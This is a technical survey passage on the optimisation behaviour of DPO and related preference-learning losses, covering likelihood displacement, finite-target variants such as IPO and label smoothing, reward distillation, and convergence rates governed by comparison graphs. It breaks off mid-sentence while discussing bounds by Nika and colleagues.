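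This is the squeezing effect, in which all responses lose probability except the one in which the model is most confident, as *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes it. Because the model uses the same parameters across contexts, the effect can spread to the contexts of preferred responses. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports the same pattern for Pythia-410M on Anthropic's data, where probability concentrated on outputs that were already likely while preferred and rejected responses both became less likely. In models that process images and text, *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) attributes the effect to rejected responses that are already easy to tell apart from the preferred ones. Their loss is small, but their contribution to the gradient can remain large.

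The push against rejected responses may still be worth keeping. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separated the two parts of DPO's gradient and found that the preferred part had most of the effect on familiar inputs. The rejected part had its effect on unfamiliar inputs, later in training, and may help explain why DPO generalises better than supervised fine-tuning.

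### Minimisers, single steps and whole paths

Some explanations of displacement do not involve gradient descent at all. One argument, which *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* recounts, holds that DPO inevitably lowers the likelihood of preferred responses. If the preferred responses have the same distribution as the reference policy's own outputs, the average change in their log-probability is

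$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\le0.$$

The identity holds for every policy. Its premise is plausible when supervised fine-tuning has fitted the preferred responses closely, but the responses annotators choose are generally not a random sample of the model's outputs. Probability rises on low-scoring pairs, so the fall in probability is not inevitable.

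Other results concern only the optimum. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL penalty with a more general family of penalties and derives a condition that a penalty must meet for the optimal policy to resist displacement. It does not prove that the condition is sufficient, and it explicitly leaves out the optimiser and the course of training.

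The theorems of Razin and colleagues concern gradient descent, but they give only the rate of change at one instant and treat hidden embeddings as free parameters. When the theorems are extended to several training samples, other prompts can add to the fall in the preferred response's probability, even when their preferences are distinct. Kim and colleagues observed a related effect in experiments: updates on one comparison also changed the probabilities of similar responses in other comparisons. They suggest this spillover as a possible cause of displacement.

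The likelihood of preferred responses can rise and then fall during training. *ACPO* (2026) tracked DPO on a model for images and text and found that the implied reward of preferred responses rose at first and then declined to about $+2$, while that of rejected responses fell to $-25$. The paper calls this likelihood displacement. But the implied reward is $\beta$ times the log-probability gained relative to the reference policy, so a positive value means that the preferred responses were still more likely than at the start. Razin and colleagues define displacement by comparing the end of training with the beginning, so this case does not meet their definition.

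A small change to the three-response example reproduces this rise and fall. The parameter is still shared, but the reference policy now gives C a probability of only 1 per cent and A and B 49.5 per cent each. With $\beta=0.1$ and step size 1, the probability of A rises for about 41 steps, to 78 per cent. It then falls as probability shifts to C, whose score grows twice as fast. A returns to its starting probability after about 87 steps and is at 11 per cent after about 142. The loss falls at every step, and an analysis of the first step would have predicted only the rise.

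## Losses and constraints that give gradient descent a finite target

The DPO loss has no minimiser on a separable sample because a larger margin always lowers it. Several methods change the loss, or limit the parameters or the number of steps, so that training ends at a finite point. Even a finite minimiser may not be unique, in which case the data do not determine the probabilities of responses that nobody compared. It may also be far from the answer that unlimited labels would give.

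### The squared loss of IPO

With $\tau=0.1$, a single label for A gives IPO a target log-probability ratio of $1/(2\tau)=5$. When 80 per cent of annotators prefer A, the ratio that minimises IPO's population loss is 3. The fitted ratio is therefore finite but too extreme, and the policy produces A 99.3 per cent of the time instead of 95.3. If the one label goes to B, the target is $-5$ and the policy produces A less than 1 per cent of the time.

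These errors cancel on average, since $0.8\times5+0.2\times(-5)=3$. With $k$ labels on the pair, of which a fraction $q$ favours A, the minimiser is $5(2q-1)$, which has mean 3 and standard deviation $4/\sqrt k$. So IPO is unbiased on a single pair, but with one label its minimiser is always off by 2 or 8. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) objects that IPO sets the same target for every pair, which is too high where the true preference is weak and too low where it is strong. The objection is right when each pair has one label and its own parameters, but repeated labels or shared parameters average the targets.

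For log-linear policies, *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) reduces IPO to linear regression. If the rows of $X$ are the feature differences between preferred and rejected responses, the change in parameters since the reference policy is

$$\hat w=\frac{1}{2\tau}(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top\mathbf 1.$$

The formula requires $X^\top X$ to be invertible, which is impossible with more features than comparisons. In that case the loss still has more than one minimiser, and gradient descent from the reference policy approaches the one that changes the parameters least.

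In the earlier sample of three responses, with one label for A over B and a uniform reference policy, the smallest change to a tabular policy that minimises the IPO loss raises the score of A by 2.5, lowers that of B by 2.5 and leaves C unchanged. The policy then generates A 92 per cent of the time and C 7.5 per cent. With the single shared parameter that raises the score of C twice as much as that of A, the minimiser is unique, at $\theta=5$, and the policy generates C 99.3 per cent of the time. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO controls the ratio between the probabilities of the two compared responses, but not how far each response's probability moves from its reference value.

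Chains of comparisons produce another finite-sample error. In IPO's population solution, also given in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), the change in a log-probability ratio is the difference between two average win rates, divided by $\tau$, so it cannot exceed 10 when $\tau=0.1$. But if annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to D, and compare nothing else, the empirical minimiser separates each neighbouring pair by 5, and so separates A from D by 15. No population of annotators could produce a separation of 15 under the sampling that IPO's theorem assumes.

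Fisch and colleagues use such chains to criticise IPO. With only A over B and B over C, the gap between A and C is 10. Adding a label for A over C shrinks it to 6.67, although the label should increase confidence in A. But 6.67 is exactly IPO's population answer for three equally sampled responses on which annotators never disagree, so the extra label corrects an error caused by the missing comparison.

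### The tail of the loss

*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) treats DPO and IPO as members of a family of losses $f(m)$, where the margin $m$ is $\beta$ times the change in the log-probability ratio. In the paper's scaling, IPO has a target margin of 1, and $\beta=0.2$ corresponds to $\tau=0.1$. When all the labels favour the same response, whether a finite minimiser exists depends on the tail of $f$, meaning its behaviour at large positive margins. The table shows whether one exists for each of the paper's six example losses, both with one label for A and with unlimited labels, 80 per cent of which favour A.

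| Loss | $f(m)$ | Minimiser, one label | Minimiser, unlimited labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | $\log(1+e^{-m})$ | None | 1.39 |
| Exponential | $e^{-m}$ | None | 0.69 |
| Savage | $1/(1+e^m)^2$ | None | 1.39 |
| Hinge | $\max(0,1-m)$ | Any $m\ge1$ | 1 |
| Truncated quadratic | $\max(0,1-m)^2$ | Any $m\ge1$ | 0.6 |
| Squared (IPO) | $(m-1)^2$ | 1 | 0.6 |

Gradient descent keeps increasing the margin under the first three losses, but the gradient shrinks as the margin grows. The hinge and truncated quadratic losses have zero gradient once the margin reaches 1, and the squared loss pushes larger margins back towards 1. Stopping at 1 can discard information about the size of the majority. For example, the hinge loss has the same population minimiser whether 51 or 99 per cent of annotators prefer A. Tang and colleagues describe the whole family as convex, but the Savage loss is concave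 at margins below $-0.69$, so its gradient also shrinks on pairs that the model ranks badly wrong.

Near the reference policy, the smooth losses all resemble a squared loss. For DPO, the approximating parabola has its minimum at a margin of 2, so early training resembles training towards a finite target, but that target exists only because the approximation drops the higher-order terms. Tang and colleagues also show that the quadratic part of the approximation penalises departures from the reference policy only on responses in the dataset, whereas the KL penalty in RLHF applies to responses sampled from the current policy. In a toy example built from mixtures of normal distributions, the dataset-weighted penalty has local minima far from the reference policy. They conclude that arguments based on global minimisation may fail in practice.

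Their experiments suggest that the choice of tail matters less than these differences imply. They trained summarisation policies for 20,000 steps with each of six losses and many values of $\beta$, using an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the judge. As the KL divergence from the starting policy grew, the win rate rose and then fell, along similar curves for all six losses. The squared and truncated quadratic losses did best at $\beta$ near 1, and the others mostly near 10. With a suitable $\beta$ and stopping point, a loss without a finite minimiser did about as well as a loss with one. This is consistent with training ending long before the losses' different limits matter.

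### Penalties, bounds, smoothed labels and early stopping

One can also keep the logistic loss and restrain the parameters. A quadratic penalty minimises

$$\widehat{\mathcal L}_n(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2,$$

where $\theta_0$ are the parameters of the reference policy. A norm bound instead minimises $\widehat{\mathcal L}_n(\theta)$ subject to $\|\theta-\theta_0\|\le R$. Fisch and colleagues study a penalty on probabilities, which they call pessimistic DPO:

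$$\widehat{\mathcal L}_n(\theta)+\kappa\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta).$$

This KL divergence reverses the argument order used in RLHF, and it is infinite if the policy gives zero probability to any response that has nonzero probability under the reference policy.

Label smoothing changes the labels instead. It treats each label as wrong with probability $\varepsilon$:

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m)-\varepsilon\log\sigma(-m).$$

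For a single label, the loss has its minimum at the margin $m=\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$. Early stopping keeps the logistic loss and returns the parameters $\theta_T$ after $T$ steps, so the choice of $T$ determines the margin.

The next table shows the bias these methods introduce. Each row uses the running example with $\beta=0.1$, sets the method's strength so that one label for A gives the correct margin, $\log4\approx1.39$, and then applies the same setting to unlimited labels. The table also includes the squared loss for comparison, with its target moved to 1.39.

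| Method | Setting | Margin, one label for A | Margin, unlimited labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared loss | Target 1.39 | 1.39 | 0.83 |
| Quadratic penalty | $\lambda=0.0029$ | 1.39 | 0.78 |
| Norm bound | $R=9.8$ | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| KL penalty from the reference policy | $\kappa=0.04$ | 1.39 | 0.43 |
| Label smoothing | $\varepsilon=0.2$ | 1.39 | 0.75 |
| Early stopping | $T=220$, $\eta=1$ | 1.39 | 0.81 |

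A setting strong enough to correct a single label is too strong for many labels. The two penalties can recover the population answer if their weights shrink as labels accumulate, for example in proportion to $1/n$, and early stopping can do so if $T$ grows. A norm bound needs no adjustment once the ball contains the ideal policy, which is one reason convergence proofs often assume such a bound. On a separable sample, though, the minimiser lies on the boundary of the ball, so $R$ determines the size of the margin and the annotators' labels affect only its direction. Choosing any of these settings well requires the true preference rate or held-out comparisons. If the single label favours B, every method in the table gives $-1.39$.

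For a tabular policy, both penalties make the minimiser unique, even on unseen responses. The quadratic penalty keeps C's score at its reference value. The KL penalty keeps C's probability at its reference value of one third, because the DPO loss does not depend on C's score and the penalty's derivative with respect to that score is $\kappa(\pi_\theta(C)-\pi_{\text{ref}}(C))$. Neither penalty prevents the shared-parameter policy from moving probability to C. With the same quadratic penalty, the unique minimiser is $\theta\approx9.6$, at which the policy produces C more than 99.99 per cent of the time.

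Label smoothing biases DPO's target. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) notes that DPO's pointwise optimum is the log-odds of whatever label distribution it receives. Smoothing with $\varepsilon=0.2$ turns a preference rate of 0.8 into 0.68, so the optimum becomes 0.75, the log-odds of 0.68. Soft labels, such as the share of several annotators who chose A, avoid this shift if they estimate the true rate well, and they give a finite target unless they equal 0 or 1. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) instead uses soft labels to shrink the gradient on pairs whose label is near one half. This slows training on ambiguous pairs but does not by itself give the margin a finite target.

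Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, remove the bias for labels that noise flips at a known rate $\varepsilon$. Writing $\ell(m)=-\log\sigma(m)$, they use

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m)-\varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon},$$

whose average over the flips is the DPO loss on clean labels. On a finite sample, the correction makes divergence worse. For one label, the second term falls like $-\varepsilon m$, so the loss has no lower limit. The weight on the gradient tends to $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$ instead of zero, which is one third at $\varepsilon=0.2$. At that flip rate, a pair with its own parameters has no minimiser whenever at least 80 per cent of its labels agree, even if they are not unanimous. On such samples, the estimator exists only within a bounded set of parameters.

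Early stopping has a different problem, because one label is not enough to determine how long to train. Training reaches the correct margin after about 45 steps if 60 per cent of annotators prefer A, 220 if 80 per cent do and 1,050 if 95 per cent do, so no single stopping time works for all three pairs. Fisch and colleagues identify a similar conflict in their bag-of-words policy. Pairs of similar responses reach the degenerate solution sooner, so a run short enough to prevent this may underfit more distinct pairs.

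### Distilling a reward model

Fisch and colleagues' main proposal replaces the label with a numerical target from a separate reward model $r$. For two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, the loss is

$$\mathbb E\Big[\big(m_\theta(x,y_1,y_2)-[r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)]\big)^2\Big],$$

where $m_\theta(x,y_1,y_2)$ is DPO's margin of $y_1$ over $y_2$.

If $r$ is finite, every target is finite. The paper's theorem states that the minimiser over all policies also maximises the RLHF objective for $r$, provided that the reference policy gives every response positive probability and the data cover every prompt and every pair of responses. The pairs need no preference labels, so a direct way to make the minimiser unique is to add responses that annotators never compared and score them with the reward model. Reusing the preference pairs, which the paper calls a natural choice, gives up this advantage.

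How close the policy gets to the population answer now depends on the reward model. If that model can set each response's reward independently and is trained on one label, its reward difference grows without limit as training continues, as happens with DPO. If training stops at a difference of 3, then with $\beta=0.1$ the policy gets a finite target of $3/\beta=30$. Distillation therefore makes the last optimisation finite, but its target depends on how the reward model was regularised, if at all. The separate model can still help if it generalises better than the policy or is easier to regularise.

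The main experiment tested robustness to a misleading correlation between length and preference. Fisch and colleagues trained an "oracle" reward model on human comparisons of summaries and used it to relabel the data. They selected training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20 and 80 per cent of the time. The oracle preferred the longer summary in 61 per cent of the pairs that differed clearly in length, so the sets that favoured short summaries were the hardest. All policies started from a small PaLM 2 model. The team tuned $\beta$ for DPO and $\tau$ for IPO on validation data and scored the final summaries with the oracle.

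When the longer summary won at most half the time, every distillation method beat both DPO and IPO. The best was usually an ensemble, which distilled from whichever of five reward models best matched the current policy and added the KL penalty. When the longer summary won more than 60 per cent of the time, distilling a single reward model worked best and again beat DPO and IPO. DPO with only the KL penalty also has a finite optimum but had no advantage over the distillation methods, so a finite target alone does not explain the gains.

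The ensemble also benefited from knowledge that a practitioner might lack. Its five members were trained on subsets with different length biases, chosen by people who knew which correlation the experiment would distort. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, where the experiment introduced no such bias, the differences were small. The ensemble beat the fine-tuned starting model in 65.8 per cent of comparisons, compared with 65.6 per cent for single-model distillation and 64.2 per cent for DPO. Single-model distillation won 48.2 per cent of its comparisons with DPO and lost the same share.

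### Conformal uncertainty sets

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LatentCP-DPO*, set the target from a measure of uncertainty. They use conformal prediction, which calibrates a model on held-out labelled data so that its sets of possible outcomes contain the true outcome with a chosen frequency. They first train a pilot policy with DPO on some of the labels, then use other labels to build, for any new pair of responses, a set of possible winners that contains the annotator's choice with probability at least $1-\gamma$. The set may contain one response, both or neither.

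The next step uses a second error level, $\alpha>\gamma$, to convert each set into a range of plausible reward differences. If the set contains only A, the range includes only differences for which the Bradley–Terry probability that A wins is at least $1-\gamma/\alpha$; otherwise, the range is unbounded. The final policy maximises its expected log-likelihood under the worst reward difference in the range, averaged over pairs that need no labels.

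With $\varepsilon=\gamma/\alpha$ and a set containing only A, the loss in terms of the margin $m$ of A over B is

$$-\log\sigma(m)+\varepsilon\max(0,m).$$

For positive margins, this loss is algebraically the same as label smoothing, and for negative margins it is the ordinary DPO loss. If the conformal set contains exactly one response and $\varepsilon<\frac12$, the minimum is at $\sigma(m)=1-\varepsilon$, so every such pair has the same finite target. If the set contains both responses or neither, the minimum is at zero margin, so the pair gets no preference.

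This can be very conservative when annotators disagree. Suppose every pair has a preference rate of 0.8, as in the running example, and the calibration sample is large. If $\gamma<0.2$, a set containing only A would miss too often, so every set contains both responses and the method returns the reference policy. If $\gamma>0.2$, $\varepsilon$ is larger still, because $\alpha$ is below 1. The target therefore stays below the correct margin of 1.39 for every permitted setting.

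Liu and colleagues bound how far the exact empirical optimiser falls short in KL-regularised reward. The bound is the sum of the policy class's approximation error, a term for conformal uncertainty and a statistical term of order $d_\Pi/n_{\text{opt}}$, up to a factor that depends on how well the data cover the relevant responses. Here $d_\Pi$ measures the complexity of the policy class and $n_{\text{opt}}$ is the number of unlabelled pairs. The result assumes that the preference model is correct and that all margins in the policy class stay below a fixed bound, which rules out divergence by assumption. A corollary for approximate optimisers adds a term proportional to the remaining gap in the training loss, but it does not show that gradient descent makes this gap small.

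More unlabelled pairs do not remove the conformal bias. For two-way comparisons, Liu and colleagues construct a case in which, after some outcomes of the pilot stage, the shortfall is with probability at least 1/16 no smaller than a constant times

$$\frac{d_\Pi}{n_{\text{opt}}}+(1-2\varepsilon)^2\Big(\gamma+\frac{1}{n_{\text{cal}}}\Big),$$

where $n_{\text{cal}}$ is the number of calibration labels. Only the first term vanishes as $n_{\text{opt}}$ grows. Their synthetic experiments with rankings show the same pattern: the shortfall declines and then levels off above zero. The optimiser was not responsible, since in 15 small test runs the training objective came within $10^{-8}$ of its global optimum.

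On Nectar, a dataset of ranked responses, a Qwen3-8B model trained with the method had a pairwise accuracy of 66.6 per cent, compared with 66.5 per cent for DPO. Its prediction sets for rankings were 2.8 per cent smaller on average. These runs used $\alpha=0.3$ and $\gamma=0.2$, so $\varepsilon$ was two thirds. In the two-response version, this value of $\varepsilon$ would set every target to zero, but the experiments used rankings of six responses, for which the constraint takes a different form.

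### Does a convex surrogate guarantee convergence?

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *RePO*, make a stronger claim about optimisation. Their method drops the reference policy and compares the average log-probability per token:

$$M_\theta=a_\theta(x,y_w)-a_\theta(x,y_l),\qquad \text{loss}=\max(0,\,c-M_\theta),$$

where $a_\theta(x,y)$ is $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ divided by the number of tokens $|y|$, and $c$ is a cut-off between 0 and 1. Once a pair reaches the cut-off, it no longer affects training. A single label therefore has finite minimisers, though not a unique one, and as with any hinge loss, they do not depend on how strongly annotators agree.

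Wu and colleagues' theorem concerns the 0–1 loss, which is 1 when the margin $x$ is negative and 0 otherwise. On an interval $[-a,b]$, its convex envelope, the largest convex function that never exceeds it, is $\max(0,-x)/a$. Both functions reach their minimum at every $x\ge0$. From this, they conclude that gradient-based training converges to solutions that match the optimum of the 0–1 loss, and that this explains the method's robustness to poor local minima.

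The theorem is correct for one margin that can move freely, but training adjusts many margins through shared parameters. Even when the total loss is convex in those parameters, its minimiser need not minimise the 0–1 loss. Suppose that a single parameter $\theta$ gives three records the margins $\theta$, $\theta$ and $-3\theta$. The ReLU loss is lowest at $\theta=-c/3$, where only the third record reaches the cut-off and the model ranks the other two wrongly. Any $\theta\ge c$ brings the first two records to or above the cut-off. The sum of the individual losses' convex envelopes need not equal the convex envelope of their sum, so gradient descent can approach the minimum of the convex loss and still get more rankings wrong than necessary.

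The loss may also not be convex in the parameters. In the earlier example with $m(\theta)=\theta(\theta-1.5)^2$, gradient descent on the ReLU loss with $c=1$ still stops near $\theta=0.5$, where the margin is 0.5, although larger values of $\theta$ give zero loss. Length normalisation adds a problem that DPO does not have. For a tabular policy with free softmax scores, $M_\theta$ contains the log of the normalising constant, multiplied by $1/|y_l|-1/|y_w|$. This term vanishes only if the two responses have equal length, and when the preferred response is longer, it makes the loss curve downwards in some directions. A convergence guarantee would need the margins to be a suitable function of the parameters. It would also need suitable step sizes, because the ReLU loss has a kink.

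RePO performs well in experiments without this guarantee. On AlpacaEval 2, it had a length-controlled win rate of 46.7 per cent with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, compared with 40.2 for DPO and 35.9 for IPO. To test the cut-off more directly, Wu and colleagues kept DPO's reference policy and changed only the loss function. The win rate rose from 48.2 to 50.3 per cent on a second Llama setup and from 70.4 to 73.8 on Gemma 2 9B. As the cut-off $c$ increased, performance rose and then fell, so it mattered where the finite target was set as well as whether there was one. SLiC-HF, an earlier hinge-loss method with an added fine-tuning term, reached only 26.9 per cent in the first Llama setup, well below DPO.

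## Convergence rates for tabular and log-linear models

For tabular and log-linear policies, the loss is convex in the parameters, so every local minimum is global. Even when the empirical loss has a finite minimiser, gradient descent may need anywhere from a few steps to many millions to get near it, depending on how much the curvature of the loss varies between directions.

### From curvature to a linear rate

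Two constants describe the curvature. A loss $f$ is smooth with constant $L$ if its gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance moved. The loss then cannot bend far from its tangent within one step, and a step of size $1/L$ lowers it by a guaranteed amount:

$$f(\theta_t)-f(\theta_{t+1})\ \ge\ \frac{1}{2L}\,\|\nabla f(\theta_t)\|^2.$$

The loss is strongly convex with constant $\gamma>0$ if it lies above a parabola at every point:

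$$f(\theta')\ \ge\ f(\theta)+\nabla f(\theta)\cdot(\theta'-\theta)+\frac{\gamma}{2}\|\theta'-\theta\|^2.$$

Minimising both sides over $\theta'$ gives the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, where $f^*$ is the lowest value of the loss:

$$\tfrac12\|\nabla f(\theta)\|^2\ \ge\ \gamma\,\big(f(\theta)-f^*\big).$$

Under this condition the gradient can be small only where the loss is close to its minimum. Combined with the guaranteed decrease, it gives

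$$f(\theta_{t+1})-f^*\ \le\ \Big(1-\frac{\gamma}{L}\Big)\big(f(\theta_t)-f^*\big).$$

The error shrinks by at least a constant factor at every step, which is called linear convergence. If $L/\gamma$ is large, a hundredfold reduction takes at most about $4.6\,L/\gamma$ steps. *Accelerated MM Algorithms for Ranking Scores Inference from Comparison Data* (Vojnovic, Yun and Zhou, 2019) uses this argument for the Bradley–Terry loss. Here the argument requires the PL condition instead of strong convexity because adding the same number to every score leaves the loss unchanged.

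In the running example, with two responses, $\beta=0.1$ and unlimited labels, 80 per cent of which favour A, the curvature is $2\beta^2\sigma(m)(1-\sigma(m))$. It falls from 0.005 at the reference policy to 0.0032 at the minimiser. The guaranteed step size is $1/0.005=200$, and near the minimiser each step of that size leaves 36 per cent of the remaining distance. A step of size 1 leaves 99.7 per cent, so reducing the distance a hundredfold takes about 1,440 steps instead of 5. Much of the slowness in the earlier examples came from steps far smaller than necessary.

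With a single label for A, no such constant exists. When the margin $m$ is large, the loss is close to $e^{-m}$ and its squared gradient is close to $2\beta^2e^{-2m}$, so the ratio of the squared gradient to the loss tends to zero as $m$ grows. The loss still falls, but only about as fast as $50/t$.

### The comparison graph sets the speed

For a tabular policy on one prompt, let $n_{yy'}$ be the number of records that compare $y$ with $y'$, and $m_{yy'}$ the current margin between them. Along any vector $v$ of changes to the scores, the curvature of the empirical DPO loss is

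$$v^\top\nabla^2\widehat{\mathcal L}_n\,v=\frac{\beta^2}{n}\sum_{\{y,y'\}}n_{yy'}\,\sigma(m_{yy'})\big(1-\sigma(m_{yy'})\big)\,(v_y-v_{y'})^2.$$

A matrix of this form is called a weighted Laplacian of the comparison graph. Each compared pair is an edge between two responses, and its weight depends on how often annotators compared the pair and how close the model's prediction is to 50 per cent. Which response won affects the curvature only through the margins. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) gives the general formula for log-linear policies, which include the tabular policy as a special case.

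The smallest eigenvalue of a Laplacian is zero, because adding the same constant to every score does not affect comparisons. If the graph splits into unconnected groups, there is one zero eigenvalue per group. Gradient descent never moves in the corresponding directions, so they do not slow convergence. The smallest non-zero eigenvalue sets the speed in the slowest remaining direction, and the largest eigenvalue limits the step size.

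The table compares four ways of choosing pairs among ten responses, with equal weight on each compared pair. The last column gives the number of steps of size $1/L$ needed to reduce the error in the slowest direction by a factor of 100, with the weights held fixed.

| Pairs compared | Number of pairs | Smallest non-zero eigenvalue | Largest eigenvalue | Ratio | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain: each response with the next | 9 | 0.098 | 3.90 | 40 | 181 |
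| Two groups of five, all pairs within each, one pair between them | 21 | 0.30 | 6.70 | 22 | 101 |
| One response with each of the others | 9 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 44 |
| All pairs | 45 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |

Gradient descent converges slowly on the chain because each step adjusts a response's score using only its direct comparisons, so an error in the gap between the first and last responses has to pass through nine links. The two groups have more than twice as many compared pairs as the chain, but convergence is only about twice as fast because a single pair connects one group to the other.

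If a dataset's pairs are drawn at random, the sample must also be large enough to reproduce the intended graph. For its bound on log-linear policies, *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* requires

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{8G^2}{\lambda}\log\frac{d}{\delta},$$

where $\lambda$ is the smallest relevant eigenvalue under the sampling distribution, $G$ bounds the gradient of a margin, $d$ is the number of directions that comparisons can identify and $\delta$ is the permitted failure probability. For a tabular policy over ten responses and $\delta=0.05$, this works out at 374 comparisons if all pairs are equally likely and about 7,640 if only the nine neighbouring pairs are. The condition is sufficient, not necessary, but it shows that a poorly connected design is costly in labels as well as in steps.

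### Large margins weaken the links

The equal weights in the table are exact only when all margins have the same size. A pair's weight is largest, at $\frac14$, when its margin $m$ is zero, and falls roughly like $e^{-|m|}$ as $|m|$ grows.

Vojnovic and colleagues include this effect in their rate. Let $d$ be the largest number of comparisons involving any one response and $a$ the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the Laplacian whose weights are the comparison counts. If all scores stay between $-\omega$ and $\omega$, gradient descent with step size $2/d$ on the summed loss reduces the error at each step by at least the fraction

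$$2c_\omega\,\frac{a}{d},\qquad c_\omega=\frac{1}{(e^{\omega}+e^{-\omega})^2}.$$

The constant $c_\omega$ is the weight of a pair whose responses have the most extreme scores, $\omega$ and $-\omega$. Treating every pair as if it had this weight keeps the bound valid but can make it very loose.

Suppose the ten responses have rewards one unit apart, so that each beats its neighbour 73 per cent of the time. In the all-pairs design, the weight is 0.197 for neighbours but only 0.0001 for the pair made up of the best and worst responses. Distant comparisons add almost nothing to the curvature, so the all-pairs graph starts to behave like a chain with a few extra links. Its ratio $L/\gamma$, with the curvature $\gamma$ taken at the minimiser, rises from 1 to about 19. The chain's ratio rises only from 40 to 51, because all its comparisons are between neighbours. The advantage of comparing all pairs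 therefore shrinks from a factor of 40 to less than 3. With one comparison per pair and labels that match the true rates on average, the bound guarantees an error reduction of 0.03 per cent per step for the all-pairs design, while the actual reduction near the minimiser is about 6 per cent.

Experiments also suggest that gradient descent's speed depends on the comparison graph. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a survey, compared gradient descent with two methods that update one response at a time, using three real datasets and random graphs. Gradient descent was relatively competitive on the random graphs, which are well connected. On the real datasets, it was substantially slower than Zermelo's iteration, the fixed-point method that Ford used. Raising the step size from $2/d$ to $1/L$, which for this loss is four divided by the Laplacian's largest eigenvalue, helped but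 left a pronounced gap on the professional tennis and algebra course data. Gradient descent did worst where the graph had bottlenecks or where some items had far more comparisons than others.

Vojnovic and colleagues proved that gradient descent and Zermelo's iteration both converge linearly, with rates that differ only by constant factors. The measurements are consistent with this but show that the constants matter. A likely reason is that gradient descent must use one step size for all responses, limited by the most-compared response, while Zermelo's iteration scales each response's update separately.

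A weak regularisation penalty gives a separable sample a minimiser, but training approaches it slowly. In the previous section, a quadratic penalty of weight 0.0029 gave a margin of 1.39 on one label for A. Near that minimiser, about three steps of size $1/L$ reduce the error a hundredfold. Weakening the penalty to 0.000003 moves the minimiser to a margin of 6.9, where the loss is so flat that the same reduction takes nearly 1,000 steps.

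Vojnovic and colleagues found a related problem when the strengths $e^r$ have a prior distribution. As the prior becomes weaker, the number of steps needed to converge grows without limit, although convergence can be fast with no prior. Convergence is slow in the common scale of the strengths, which does not affect any predicted preference. They address this by rescaling the estimates after each step.

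### Adding prompt embeddings

Language models share parameters across prompts, so the convergence rate cannot depend only on the comparison graph over responses. *The Role of Preference Data and Unembeddings in the Convergence Rate of DPO*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, derives a linear rate for gradient descent on finite samples without assuming that the scores of different responses are independent. It assumes that the model class contains the truth (the realisable setting), as when preferences follow a Bradley–Terry model whose reward is linear in representations of the prompt and response. The rate depends on the condition number of the matrix of prompt embeddings (the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value), the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the comparison graph, and the graph's maximum degree.

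In a simple model, the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$ is $h_x\cdot W_y$, where $h_x$ is a fixed embedding of the prompt and $W_y$ is a trainable vector for the response. If every prompt has the same comparison graph, each eigenvalue of the Hessian at zero margin is, up to a common factor, the product of an eigenvalue of the average of $h_xh_x^\top$ and an eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian, so the two eigenvalue ratios multiply. Embeddings with a condition number of 10 contribute a factor of $10^2=100$. The total ratio is then 100 when all pairs of ten responses are compared and about 4,000 for the chain. Choosing better pairs to compare can remove the delay due to the graph, but the embeddings' factor of 100 remains.

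The paper also reports that the learned reward differences converge to the true ones. On a fixed sample of random labels, gradient descent converges to the sample's minimiser, so more steps alone cannot recover the true differences. The sample must also contain enough information about the true preference rates.

### Estimation error and optimisation error

The distance between a trained policy and the ideal one thus has two parts. Estimation error is the distance from the sample's minimiser to the population's, and only more or better data can reduce it. Optimisation error is the remaining distance from the trained policy to the sample's minimiser. With 10,000 labels on the pair in the running example, the fitted margin has a standard deviation of 0.025. Gradient descent from the reference policy brings the optimisation error below 0.025 after three steps with step size 200, or after about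 1,150 steps with step size 1. Further steps fit the sample more exactly but do not reliably improve the policy.

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, bound both parts for RLHF and DPO. They assume finitely many prompts and responses, Bradley–Terry preferences, rewards between 0 and 1 that are linear in $d_R$ features, and log-linear policies with $d_P$ features. They measure performance by the suboptimality gap $G$, which is the highest achievable expected reward minus the policy's expected reward. Both methods maximise reward minus a KL penalty, so they lose some reward even with perfect data. A separate term $D$ accounts for this loss, which is at most about $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference policy to the reward-maximising one.

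The first two theorems assume that training finds an exact minimiser. For RLHF, Theorem 4.1 gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$G_{\text{RLHF}}=\Theta\left(\Lambda_R\sqrt{\frac{d_R+\log(6/\delta)}{S_R^2\,n}+\nu F^2}\right)+D,\qquad S_R=\frac{1}{2+e^{2F}+e^{-2F}}.$$

The symbol $\Theta$ means that upper and lower bounds agree up to a constant. $F$ limits the length of the reward parameters, and $S_R$ is the weight of a pair with margin $2F$, the same quantity that slowed gradient descent. $\Lambda_R$ is large when the compared pairs hardly differ in some direction of the feature space, and $\nu$ is a small positive number that keeps it finite. For DPO, Theorem 4.2 gives

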